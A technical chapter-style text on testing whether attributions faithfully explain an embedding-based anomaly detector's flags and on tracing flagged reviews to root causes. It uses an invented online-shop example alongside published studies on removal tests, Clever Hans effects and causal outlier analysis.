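Suppose an attribution method marks "limescale" as the main reason for the kettle review's flag, although the tribunal phrase looks far stranger. The method may be wrong about what the detector responded to, in which case the shop needs a better method. But if the detector did respond mainly to "limescale", the explanation is faithful and the detector needs improving. The moderator can't tell which is true from how sensible the explanation looks.

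### Removing the highlighted words

The usual test removes the words that an explanation ranks highest and scores the text again. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use two versions for text classifiers. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the highlighted words disappear, and sufficiency is the fall when only the highlighted words remain. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. If $E$ is the set of highlighted tokens and $w_E$ the text reduced to those tokens, the equivalents for an anomaly score are

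$$\text{Comp}(E) = s(w) - s(w_{\setminus E}), \qquad \text{Suff}(E) = s(w) - s(w_E).$$

Deleting the tribunal phrase produced a drop of 0.07, which is the phrase's comprehensiveness. That figure means little without a comparison, such as the $-0.01$ for the six tokens about the handle.

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested five attribution methods on six text datasets. In many cases, the explanations scored better on texts from outside the model's training domain than on familiar ones. They call these higher scores misleading and recommend comparing them with a random baseline. This matters for anomaly detection because flagged texts tend to come from outside the normal domain.

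When Hase and colleagues gave every method the same computing budget, only their own search procedure consistently found better sets of words than a random search. LIME and integrated gradients were among the methods that did not.

### The flaw in removal tests

Removing words produces texts unlike any in the encoder's training data, such as "the adjourned until Thursday". This damage may change a classifier's prediction in either direction, but it tends to raise an anomaly detector's score, because that score measures how much the input differs from normal texts.

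Sufficiency is affected most, because no normal review is six tokens long. Suppose the tribunal phrase alone scores 0.85 and six tokens about the handle alone score 0.83. Both scores mainly reflect the short length. Comprehensiveness leaves most of the review in place, but it favours explanations whose words form a phrase that can be deleted without breaking a sentence. If an explanation highlights six scattered words, deleting them breaks six sentences, which might add 0.03 to the score and hide most of a real drop of 0.05.

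Hase and colleagues object to removal tests because a model's response to strange inputs depends on things that nobody expects an explanation to reflect. They reject another argument that critics often make, that nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strange input changed the output, because for a given trained model the replaced words plainly caused the change. In their hypothetical example, a BERT model is trained to rate the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask marker, which never occurred in that training, so the model's output for the marker depends largely on its starting weights and other training settings. Every removal score for that model includes this output.

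The scores can also be manipulated. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test texts. Their method works because a model can distinguish shortened texts from whole ones and treat them differently.

One remedy is to train the model on damaged texts. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with most of its tokens replaced, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) masks random tokens in half of each training batch, then checks that the masked test inputs still resemble the training data before measuring faithfulness. A shop that did this would have to retrain its encoder and embed its reference reviews again, and the test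 would then apply to the new detector rather than the original. A customer of a commercial embedding service can't retrain the encoder this way.

Replacing the suspicious phrase with ordinary words takes less work. Swapping the tribunal phrase for a remark about the lid lowered the score to 0.38, and the text still reads like a review. Trying several replacements is better than trying one, because each replacement affects the score in its own way.

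*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) separates two requirements that are often confused in these tests. An attribution should predict the effects of changes to the input within a set tolerance, and the changed inputs should be of a kind found in the model's training data. Gradient methods fail the first requirement because a gradient describes only the effects of small changes, and removal methods fail the second.

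### Planted anomalies, scrambled weights and agreement

A tester who plants the anomaly knows the right answer in advance. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes adding coughs to recordings of happy speech and training an emotion classifier on the altered data. The classifier's AUROC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so it was evidently using the coughs. A correct explanation should therefore identify when the coughs occur.

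The shop could insert a line from a court report into 1,000 normal reviews and keep those whose scores then cross the threshold. These reviews scored below the threshold before the insertion, so the inserted line caused the change. If an attribution method ranks that line highest in 90 per cent of them, it can find inserted phrases, but it might still fail on a review whose style is slightly odd throughout.

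Another test replaces the encoder's trained weights with random numbers and computes the explanation again. If the same words stand out, the explanation doesn't depend on anything the encoder learned, and may just favour long or rare words. An anomaly detector's reference set is worth replacing too. Attention weights fail this second test because they don't depend on the reference set. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a wrong explanation can also change when the weights do.

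Agreement between methods doesn't prove that an explanation is right. LIME and sampled Shapley values both score texts with many words missing, so the same distortion can lead them to the same wrong word. Methods can also disagree without either being wrong if they compare the text with different baselines.

An explanation that changes after retraining can still be correct. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally good models can rely on different features from a correlated pair, so a ranking that stays the same across those models must misrepresent some of them or leave the pair unranked. If two encoders detect anomalies equally well but one relies on "tribunal" and the other on "adjourned", faithful explanations of them should differ.

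### Right items for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that people believed could do arithmetic. Investigators found that he was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language. Machine-learning researchers use his name for models that get correct answers by relying on irrelevant features.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* looked for such cases in two image collections, one of handwritten digits with artificial corruptions and one of product photographs in which people had outlined the defects. It compared three detectors:

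- a kernel density estimator, which uses a soft minimum over distances to all the normal images
- an autoencoder
- a deep one-class model, which measures distance in the feature space of a trained network

Layer-wise relevance propagation divided each image's anomaly score among its pixels. Explanation accuracy was the cosine similarity between this relevance map and the marked defect. Subtracting it from AUROC gave a "Clever Hans score". The table reverses the subtraction to show AUROC and explanation accuracy separately, on a scale of 0 to 100, for some of the worst cases.

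| Detector | Actual anomaly | AUROC | Explanation accuracy | Where the relevance fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimator | Small holes in wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | The wood's ordinary stripes |
| Autoencoder | Contamination in the centre of a bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | Fine details near the edge |
| Deep one-class model | Open zipper | 92.4 | 17.5 | Border between fabric and background |
| Deep one-class model | Stripe across a digit | 100.0 | 40.3 | Edges of the stripe |

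AUROC measures only whether defective items rank above normal ones, so it can't reveal any of this.

The researchers blame the structure of the detectors more than the data. In high-dimensional spaces, distances between points become increasingly similar, and the kernel density estimator's score then approximates

$$\lVert x - \bar x \rVert^2 + \text{constant},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average normal image. Ordinary stripes differ from the average over the whole picture and outweigh a few small holes. The autoencoder fails differently. It can sometimes reconstruct a large defect more easily than harmless detail, so the error appears in the wrong place. The deep model's features compress some of the directions in which an anomaly could occur. Averaging the three standardized scores gave the best balance of detection and explanation accuracy, though the deep model alone had a higher AUROC.

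The Clever Hans score can also be misleading. If a defect covers 100 pixels and the relevance map highlights only one of them, the cosine similarity is only 0.1, even though the map points to the right place. A low similarity can also mean that the relevance map is wrong and the detector is working properly.

A later study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), tested its explanations by changing the images. It examined D2Neighbors, a detector that compares the pixels of a photograph with those of normal ones. On five types of product, the detector's average F1, which combines precision with the share of defects found, was 0.92. The relevance maps mostly covered the real defects, but part of the anomaly score came from fine-grained variation in the background.

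If the maps were right, smoothing away fine detail should make the detector perform worse. The researchers switched to an image-resizing method that smooths away this detail. F1 fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4 to 26 per cent, even though image quality had improved. The original test set could not have revealed the problem, because its images had been resized in the same way as the training images. Blurring every image before scoring brought F1 to 0.94 with the old resizing method and 0.93 with the new one. PatchCore's F1 also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85, and recovered with blurring, although PatchCore is the more sophisticated patch-based detector.

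Kauffmann and colleagues found a similar fault in PubMedCLIP, an encoder trained on medical images and their captions. Using BiLRP, which traces similarity to pairs of input features, they showed that two X-rays of COVID-19 patients had similar embeddings because both had text printed on them. A classifier built on these embeddings was 88.6 per cent accurate overall, but on images from the more varied of its two sources, it diagnosed COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the patients who did not have it. A distance-based detector that used such an encoder would rely on the same distorted similarities.

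### Evidence from text

Text models use irrelevant features too. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) cites a study in which BERT-based classifiers distinguished translated from original writing partly by recognizing topics that happened to be more common in one class. The regular formatting that identified GPT-4o's peer reviews in Dugan and colleagues' work is a comparable case.

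For embedding-based anomaly detectors, the evidence is more indirect. *TAD-Bench* (2025) reports AUROCs above 0.8 on spam for several combinations of embedding and detector, and suggests that web addresses, nonsense and repetition explain these scores. It bases this partly on the results varying little between embeddings. This is a reasonable guess, but not the result of an attribution test. If it is right, the detectors could miss a carefully written scam with none of these signs.

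*When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) reports a more direct test, on detectors of machine-written text. The researchers suspected that the detectors relied on one feature direction. They shuffled each text's tokens to destroy its meaning, sorted the shuffled texts along that direction, and labelled the top ones positive and the bottom ones negative. The detectors could still separate the two groups. Sorting along perpendicular directions did not have the same effect, so scrambling alone did not explain the result.

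The shop could use the same design to check whether length affects the score. It would shuffle 1,000 normal reviews and compare the scores of the longest and shortest. Since every text is equally scrambled, a consistent gap would suggest that it does, regardless of what the reviews say.

Cao and colleagues marked the anomalous words in three datasets, which are the nearest text equivalent of the outlined product defects. Researchers could also use those labels to test explanations of whole-text detectors, by checking how often the words an explanation identifies match the marked ones.

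### A theoretical limit

Even with better testing, an attribution can't be used to answer every question about a model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

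Suppose the score depends on a single number $z$, which is 0 in the baseline and 2 in the review. The score is 0.30 for the baseline and 0.47 for the review, so completeness requires an attribution of 0.17. In one model, the score rises steadily between the two points. In another, it climbs to 0.55 at $z = 1.5$ and then falls to 0.47. The attribution is 0.17 in both models, even though raising $z$ slightly above 2 would raise the score in the first and, if the fall continues, lower it in the second.

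The theorem generalizes this example. Suppose someone uses only a feature's attribution to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near a given input, such as "rising" and "falling". Let specificity and sensitivity be the probabilities of deciding correctly under each description, in the worst case over all the models that fit it. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

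A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so the attribution allows no better guarantee than guessing.

Two conditions apply. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline must lie outside the region in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that region with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't.

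The theorem therefore applies to attributions that pass through a neural encoder. A Mahalanobis distance can still be divided exactly among embedding dimensions, because its formula is known.

A worst-case result over all models might have little bearing on the networks people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether small changes to the feature would affect the output much. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was near chance.

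### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues do not conclude that such questions are unanswerable. Anyone who can define the question precisely can change the input and run the model again. Suppose a model's output can never change faster than its input, and the question is whether a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can move the output by at least 0.01. If the feature has no effect, random trials will never suggest otherwise. If it does, $n$ trials will detect it with a probability of at least

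$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^n,$$

which is 92 per cent for five trials. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten, about 20,000 trials are needed to exceed 90 per cent.

The moderator's question is often much easier to answer. The moderator can remove the tribunal phrase and rescore the kettle review once to see whether it still crosses the threshold, though the problem of damaged text still applies. An attribution can help the moderator choose which phrase to remove.

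### Detecting, explaining and interpreting

Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, measured how well good anomaly detectors also explain the anomalies. Their benchmark, SHAD, contains 215 recordings from a distributed storage system, each tracking 171 named metrics for about 18 hours. The researchers deliberately caused disk, server and software failures and labelled the metrics of the components they had targeted.

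The researchers tested 18 detectors and explained three of the best by dividing each anomaly score among the metrics. The resulting rankings were hardly better than random at identifying the labelled metrics. They were worst for disk failures, which had as few as 4 labelled metrics, and best for simultaneous software failures, which had about 140. These results don't prove that the rankings misrepresented the detectors. A failed disk can disturb unlabelled metrics elsewhere in the system, and a ranking that correctly reflects the detector's response to those would still miss the labelled ones.

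The researchers also gave each recording to five large language models as summary statistics, an image, or a written description of that image. The models had to say whether there was an anomaly, name an affected metric, locate the anomaly in time, and judge its type and severity. The best model named an affected metric correctly only 4 per cent of the time. A random choice would be correct about 2 per cent of the time for a single disk failure but 82 per cent for simultaneous software failures, so the 4 per cent result is surprisingly low and may partly reflect how the benchmark scored the answers.

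Most of the models reported an anomaly in every recording, including the normal ones. Telling them whether an anomaly was present improved their accuracy by an average of 7.2 percentage points at naming a metric and 7.9 points at identifying when the anomaly occurred. Also telling them which components were affected helped them identify when it occurred, but had almost no effect on their judgements of severity.

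These figures are weak evidence of how well a language model would explain an odd review. The models had to find a pattern in 171 columns of measurements, whereas a review is text, the form they handle best. An embedding also lacks named columns like SHAD's. The detectors' results are more relevant, because dividing a reconstruction error among dimensions works the same way for an embedding.

### Measuring decisions

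An explanation can be faithful and still fail to help the person who reads it. The 13 people who tried AnomalyExplainer rated how useful they found it, which doesn't show whether they made better decisions. To find out, the shop could give one group of moderators flagged reviews with highlighted words and another group the same reviews without highlighting, then compare how often each group correctly told fraud from false alarms. A third group should see the reviews with random words highlighted. If that group did as well as the first, any benefit would have come from having words highlighted at all, regardless of which ones.

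## From an explanation of the score to a root cause

Suppose the moderator has established that the tribunal phrase raises the kettle review's score by 0.07. The right response depends on how the phrase got into the review and why the reference set has nothing like it.

### Three kinds of cause

It helps to sort causes by where the shop would have to act to prevent another flag.

The cause can be in the text itself. If the reviewer accidentally pasted a line from another window into the review, removing that line fixes the problem.

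The cause can also be a fault in the encoder or the reference set. Suppose the shop has just started selling in a country where buyers take disputes over faulty goods to a consumer tribunal. Reviews there often mention hearings, but the 10,000 reference reviews were all written before the shop started selling there. The kettle review is then normal, and the shop needs a newer reference set. A new product line, a new review template or a language that the encoder handles badly could also make normal reviews look anomalous.

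Finally, the cause can be an event in the world that produced this text and may produce more. The review may be part of a fraud campaign, or a software update may have made the review form mix text from two browser tabs. The shop would have to block accounts or repair the form, because editing one review would not prevent more like it.

In all three stories, the highlighted words, "the tribunal adjourned until Thursday", raise the score by the same amount. The attribution depends only on the text, the encoder and the reference set, which are the same in all three, so even a perfectly faithful attribution can't distinguish them.

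The categories also overlap. Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar (2025) stress in *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems* that an anomaly is always relative to some notion of normality. Every flag therefore requires both a text and a reference set that lacks similar texts, and an accidental paste is also an event. The shop's choice of which to call the root cause depends partly on what it can change.

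### Contributions of noise terms

Most methods for explaining outliers look for features that separate them from normal data. In *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022) argue that these features don't necessarily cause the outliers, because both may have a common cause. If the faulty form inserts stray text and also removes capital letters, the missing capitals will distinguish the garbled reviews, but restoring them won't repair the form.

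Their own method starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects and no loops. Each variable $X_j$ is a function of its direct causes, or parents, and a noise term $N_j$ that stands for everything else:

$$X_j = f_j(\text{PA}_j, N_j)$$

The analyst needs to know the graph and the functions, and must be able to work out each noise value from the observed data. The outlier score of the target variable $X_n$ converts any existing anomaly score $\tau$ into a measure of rarity, much as DiFA does with its word scores:

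$$S(x_n) = -\log P\bigl(\tau(X_n) \ge \tau(x_n)\bigr)$$

For each variable, the analyst then asks whether the target would still have been so extreme if that variable's noise had taken a random normal value. Let $P_I$ be the probability of a target at least as extreme as the observed one when the noise terms in a set $I$ are random and the others keep their actual values. Adding variable $j$ to the random ones gives the contribution

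$$C(j \mid I) = \log \frac{P_I}{P_{I \cup \{j\}}}.$$

A noise term's contribution depends on which other noise terms are already random, so the method averages it over all the orders in which the terms can be made random. These averages are Shapley values, and they add up to the score $S(x_n)$.

Noise terms separate what went wrong at a variable from what that variable inherited from its parents. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a retail website responds very slowly to one customer, and the services behind it are also slow. The web service contributes 58 per cent of the outlier score and the database 40 per cent. The shipping and buying services contribute 1 per cent each, because their delays came from the database they depend on.

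Common events contribute little to the score. *Anomaly Attribution*, a documentation page for DoWhy, an open-source library that implements the method, gives the example of rolling a 1 on both a four-sided and a hundred-sided die. The score is $\log 400$, of which the four-sided die contributes 23 per cent and the hundred-sided die 77 per cent.

### A chain of three variables

The largest deviation can occur downstream of the true cause. Suppose the shop records three daily counts: errors in the review form ($X$), garbled reviews ($Y$) and flags ($Z$). Measured as deviations from their averages, in suitable units, they follow

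$$X = N_X, \qquad Y = X + N_Y, \qquad Z = Y + N_Z,$$

where the noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. One day a software fault pushes $N_X$ to 2. The other two noise terms are 1, a value that normal noise reaches or exceeds 16 per cent of the time. The first two variables reproduce an example from Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, an earlier version of the work, and flags extend it by one step.

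| Variable | Deviation | In standard deviations | Own noise | Contribution to the score of $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form errors ($X$) | 2 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.68 |
| Garbled reviews ($Y$) | 3 | 2.12 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Flags ($Z$) | 4 | 2.31 | 1 | 0.94 |

The number of flags deviates most, both in raw units and in standard deviations, but it is normal for a day with so many garbled reviews. An investigator who started with the largest deviation would examine the detector and find nothing wrong.

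The form contributes most to the score. The probability of $Z$ reaching 4 is 1.05 per cent, so the score is 4.56. If $N_X$ becomes random first, while the other two keep their values of 1, $Z$ reaches 4 only when $N_X$ is at least 2. This has a probability of 2.3 per cent, so $N_X$ contributes 3.78. If $N_X$ becomes random last, the probability of $Z$ reaching 4 falls from 7.9 to 1.05 per cent, so it contributes 2.02. If it becomes random second, it contributes 2.24. The average of these three contributions is 2.68, or 59 per cent of the score.

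An effect can thus be a stronger outlier than its cause, but seldom by much. For any two variables,

$$P\bigl(S(Y) \ge c + \Delta \mid S(X) \ge c\bigr) \le \frac{P(S(Y) \ge c+\Delta)}{P(S(X) \ge c)} \le e^{-\Delta},$$

provided $c$ is a score that $X$ can actually take. In the example, flags score 0.78 more than form errors, and the bound for such a gap is 46 per cent. For a gap of 5, it is 0.7 per cent. The rule applies only to scores based on probabilities. Janzing and colleagues show that it fails for standard deviations when $Y = X^3$, since a large deviation in $X$ then produces a far larger one in $Y$.

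### What the method needs to know

Budhathoki and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 random graphs with linear equations, planting one to five causes upstream of each outlier. The method ranked the planted causes better than a simple ordering by standard deviations. When 40 per cent of the arrows were missing from the graph, its ranking got worse but was still at least as good as the simple ordering. They warn against generalizing from these results, because they see no reason to expect sensible output if the assumed functions are badly wrong.

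They also traced four days of extreme flow in an English river to high flows at stations on its three tributaries. Rain presumably caused those high flows, but it was not among the measured variables. The method can only identify causes that someone has recorded, so a shop that doesn't log the version of its review form can't use it to trace an anomaly to that version.

Later methods require less knowledge. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2024) uses the graph without the functions. Its Smooth Traversal procedure scores each variable separately and picks the one whose score rises most above its highest-scoring parent's. In the example, the three scores are 3.78, 4.08 and 4.56, so the rises are 3.78, 0.29 and 0.48. The procedure correctly picks form errors.

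Their other procedure, Score Ordering, needs no graph. It lists variables from the highest score down and stops when the next score is far enough below the top one. With three variables that have at most one parent each, 95 per cent confidence requires a gap of $\log 60$, or about 4.1. Here it would list all three variables, which would include the root cause but not narrow the search.

The guarantees for both procedures assume a single root cause and a graph in which only one path connects any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. In simulations on graphs without that restriction, Smooth Traversal was among the best methods and Score Ordering did less well. On data from real cloud software, Score Ordering often performed well, but older methods sometimes beat both procedures.

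*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) gives a way to produce a shortlist when the graph is unknown and contains loops, as long as the equations are linear and the disturbance is strong. The shortlist contains the root causes and any of their parents that lie on a loop with them. Another option is to learn the graph from data, but Schkoda and Janzing note that this often depends on restrictive assumptions that nobody can verify. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) combines a learned graph with Shapley values, and reports that the method may miss a root cause smaller than the ordinary noise.

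An outlier can also count against a proposed causal graph. Suppose form errors score 10 and garbled reviews score 5. If the errors caused the garbling, one fault explains both. If the garbling caused the errors, one unlikely event must explain the garbling and another must explain why the errors were so much more extreme, each with a probability of about 0.7 per cent. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) turns this reasoning into statistical tests that can reject a wrong graph from a single outlier.

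### Why embedding dimensions have no such graph

None of this works on the 768 dimensions of an embedding, because no dimension causes another. The encoder computes them all from the same token vectors. Changing dimension 412 by hand changes the anomaly score but not the other 767 dimensions. The dimensions are correlated because they share a cause, the text, and the encoder's weights tie them to it in related ways.

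The dimensions also have no noise terms of their own. A fixed encoder normally gives the same text the same embedding every time, so the text fully determines the value of dimension 412. In a causal graph, every arrow into a dimension would come from the text, so the text and whatever produced it would account for the whole outlier score. Score Ordering could still run on the dimensions, but its guarantee assumes that the root cause is one of them.

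Each layer in a language model feeds the next, so researchers can change one layer and observe the effect on the next. But a feature that tracks a concept may still have little effect on the model's output. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) switched off fifteen features that responded to particular names in GPT-2 small, and the model still chose the right name in 98 per cent of test prompts.

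Causal analysis of flagged texts therefore has to use recorded variables, such as source, time, author, product, market and software version. Someone who knows the business draws a graph of which variables affect which. DoWhy's *Finding Root Causes of Changes in a Supply Chain* does this for a retailer's orders, where demand and constraints affect the quantity submitted, which affects the quantity confirmed and then the quantity received. In the shop's graph, the market might affect both the software version and the subjects that reviewers mention, and all three might affect the anomaly score. A review is too complicated for anyone to recover a single noise value from it, so the graph would have to use summaries such as the review's length, its share of legal words or the anomaly score itself.

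Many teams will have neither a complete graph nor enough data to fit one. They can still narrow down the cause by changing the text or the reference set, or by comparing groups of flagged texts.

### Editing the text

A counterfactual edit is a change to the text that brings its score below the threshold. The moderator looks for the smallest one, on the assumption that it will isolate what mattered. These invented edits all bring the kettle review below 0.42:

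| Edit | Tokens changed | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole tribunal phrase | 6 | 0.40 |
| Delete "tribunal", "adjourned" and "Thursday" | 3 | 0.41 |
| Add "would buy again" | 3 | 0.41 |

The two smallest edits suggest different explanations. One removes legal vocabulary, and the other keeps the tribunal but adds the recommendation that most reviews contain. If the moderator only accepts edits that leave readable sentences, adding the recommendation is the smallest. The result also depends on how the moderator measures the size of an edit, and a lower threshold could rule out all three edits.

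An edit can also change several things at once. Deleting the tribunal phrase removes a legal subject, shortens the review and repairs the sentence about limescale that the phrase interrupted. To separate these effects, the moderator could replace the phrase with six tokens about kettles that interrupt the sentence just as abruptly. If the score stays near 0.47, the interruption probably matters more than the legal subject.

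Even a carefully controlled edit shows only what changes the score. Deleting the tribunal phrase lowers the score whether the phrase came from a slip, a genuine dispute or a fraudster. Budhathoki and colleagues make the same point about an earlier method that explains outliers by the actions that would return them to normal. Those actions are relative to a prediction model, so they may not address the real cause.

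### Changing the reference set

If the moderator suspects that the reference set is out of date, the shop can add reviews of the missing kind and score the kettle review again. Suppose it adds 50 verified reviews from the new market, and the score falls from 0.47 to 0.33. The drop supports the idea that the old set lacked normal reviews like this one.

The fall in the score should be compared with the fall from adding other texts, because adding texts can never raise a nearest-neighbour score. The third-smallest distance can only stay the same or shrink as the set grows. The 50 new reviews may have nothing to do with tribunals and lower the score only because they resemble the kettle review in length or product. The shop should also try 50 recent reviews from its old markets, matched for product and length. If they lower the score just as much, the reference set had too few recent kettle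 reviews in general.

The shop must also recalculate the threshold, since normal reviews may score lower with the larger reference set. With Mahalanobis distance, new texts change the mean and the covariance matrix, which can raise some reviews' scores and lower others.

Adding texts to the reference set because they look normal is risky. If the kettle review belongs to a fraud campaign, other reviews from the same campaign will be close to it. With $k = 3$, adding three of them is enough to lower the kettle review's score so that it no longer looks anomalous. Filling a genuine gap in the reference set lowers the score in the same way, so the shop needs evidence from outside the embeddings, such as proof of purchase, before it treats a review as normal.

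To test the encoder, the shop can instead keep the texts fixed. It can store 1,000 old reviews with their embeddings and embed the same reviews again each month. If the new embeddings differ by more than rounding error, the encoder or the preparation of its input has changed. New reviews would then look unusual because the shop is comparing them with embeddings made before the change. If the embeddings match, the encoder has not changed, though it may always have handled some kinds of text badly.

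### Grouping flagged texts

A single flagged review can have many explanations, so the shop can look for patterns across a group of them. It can cluster its flagged reviews by their embeddings, or by how they differ from their nearest neighbours, and compare the metadata of each cluster with that of unflagged reviews from the same period.

In this invented example, reviews from version 5.2 of the shop's app are flagged far more often than those from version 5.1.

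| Market | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing markets | 9 of 900 flagged (1%) | 1 of 100 flagged (1%) |
| New market | 10 of 100 flagged (10%) | 90 of 900 flagged (10%) |
| Total | 19 of 1,000 flagged (1.9%) | 91 of 1,000 flagged (9.1%) |

Within each market, version 5.2 makes no difference to the flag rate. The totals make it look as if it garbles reviews only because the shop released it mainly in the new market, where the flag rate is high for some other reason, perhaps because the reference set contains no reviews from there.

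Comparing within markets works because the market influenced which version customers received. It would be a mistake to compare within groups that the version itself creates, because if version 5.2 did garble reviews, a comparison of only garbled reviews could show equal flag rates and hide the fault. The shop therefore needs at least a rough causal graph to choose which variables to hold constant, and it can only do this for variables it recorded.

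A metadata field can also look relevant by chance. If the shop compares 20 independent fields and treats a difference as real when chance would produce it 5 per cent of the time, it has a 64 per cent probability of finding at least one false lead. It should check any promising field on the following week's reviews.

Comparing groups of texts can also reveal changes that no single text shows. One such change is embedding drift, a gradual or sudden shift in the embeddings of incoming texts. Suppose normal reviews typically lie 0.4 from the average embedding, and a change moves every new review by 0.05 in the same direction. That shift is too small to notice in one review. But in the average of 400 independent reviews, the random variation shrinks to about $0.4/\sqrt{400} = 0.02$, so the shift becomes noticeable. To test whether the shift could be due to chance, the shop can pool the old and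 new reviews, split them at random into two groups many times, and check how often the two groups' averages are at least as far apart as those of the actual old and new reviews.

A positive result shows only that something changed. The cause could be a new encoder version, a different mix of products, a seasonal topic or a fraud campaign. Re-embedding the stored reviews checks for an encoder change, and comparing reviews of the same product checks for a change in the product mix.

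Causal methods also exist for group-level changes. Blöbaum, Götz and colleagues (2024) describe DoWhy-GCM, the part of DoWhy that uses causal graphs. It can find root causes of single outliers and of differences between two datasets. The shop could use it to divide a rise in the average anomaly score among changes in market, product mix and software version, as the supply-chain example does for a weekly change in the quantity received. The shop would still need a causal graph of those variables.

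### Describing the group in language

Metadata may not include the property that the flagged texts share. The shop can give a language model 30 flagged reviews and 30 normal ones and ask how the groups differ. Or it can compare how often sparse features occur in each group, as Jiang and colleagues' toolkit does. Either method might show that flagged reviews mention legal proceedings, seldom recommend the product and use long sentences. The moderator should then count how often each property occurs in reviews the language model has not seen, since the model may have generalized from two or three striking examples.

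Even if a count confirms that a property is more common in the flagged reviews, the property may not affect their scores. If most of those reviews come from the new market, the description will include anything common there, such as local spellings and delivery companies. The shop can rule out some of these properties by comparing the flagged reviews with unflagged ones from the same market, about the same products and of similar length. It can then edit each remaining property out of several reviews and score them again.

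Some explanations will pass all these checks. Suppose the flagged reviews contain stray legal text, come mostly from version 5.2 even within each market, and stop scoring high when the moderator deletes the legal text. The form may be mixing text from different tabs, or a fraudster may prefer the new app. The shop could test the form by submitting the same ordinary review through both versions, with a court report open in another tab. If the legal text appears only in reviews sent through version 5.2, the form is at fault. If it doesn't appear with either version, the fault may occur only under conditions the test didn't reproduce, and the shop should also look at the accounts.
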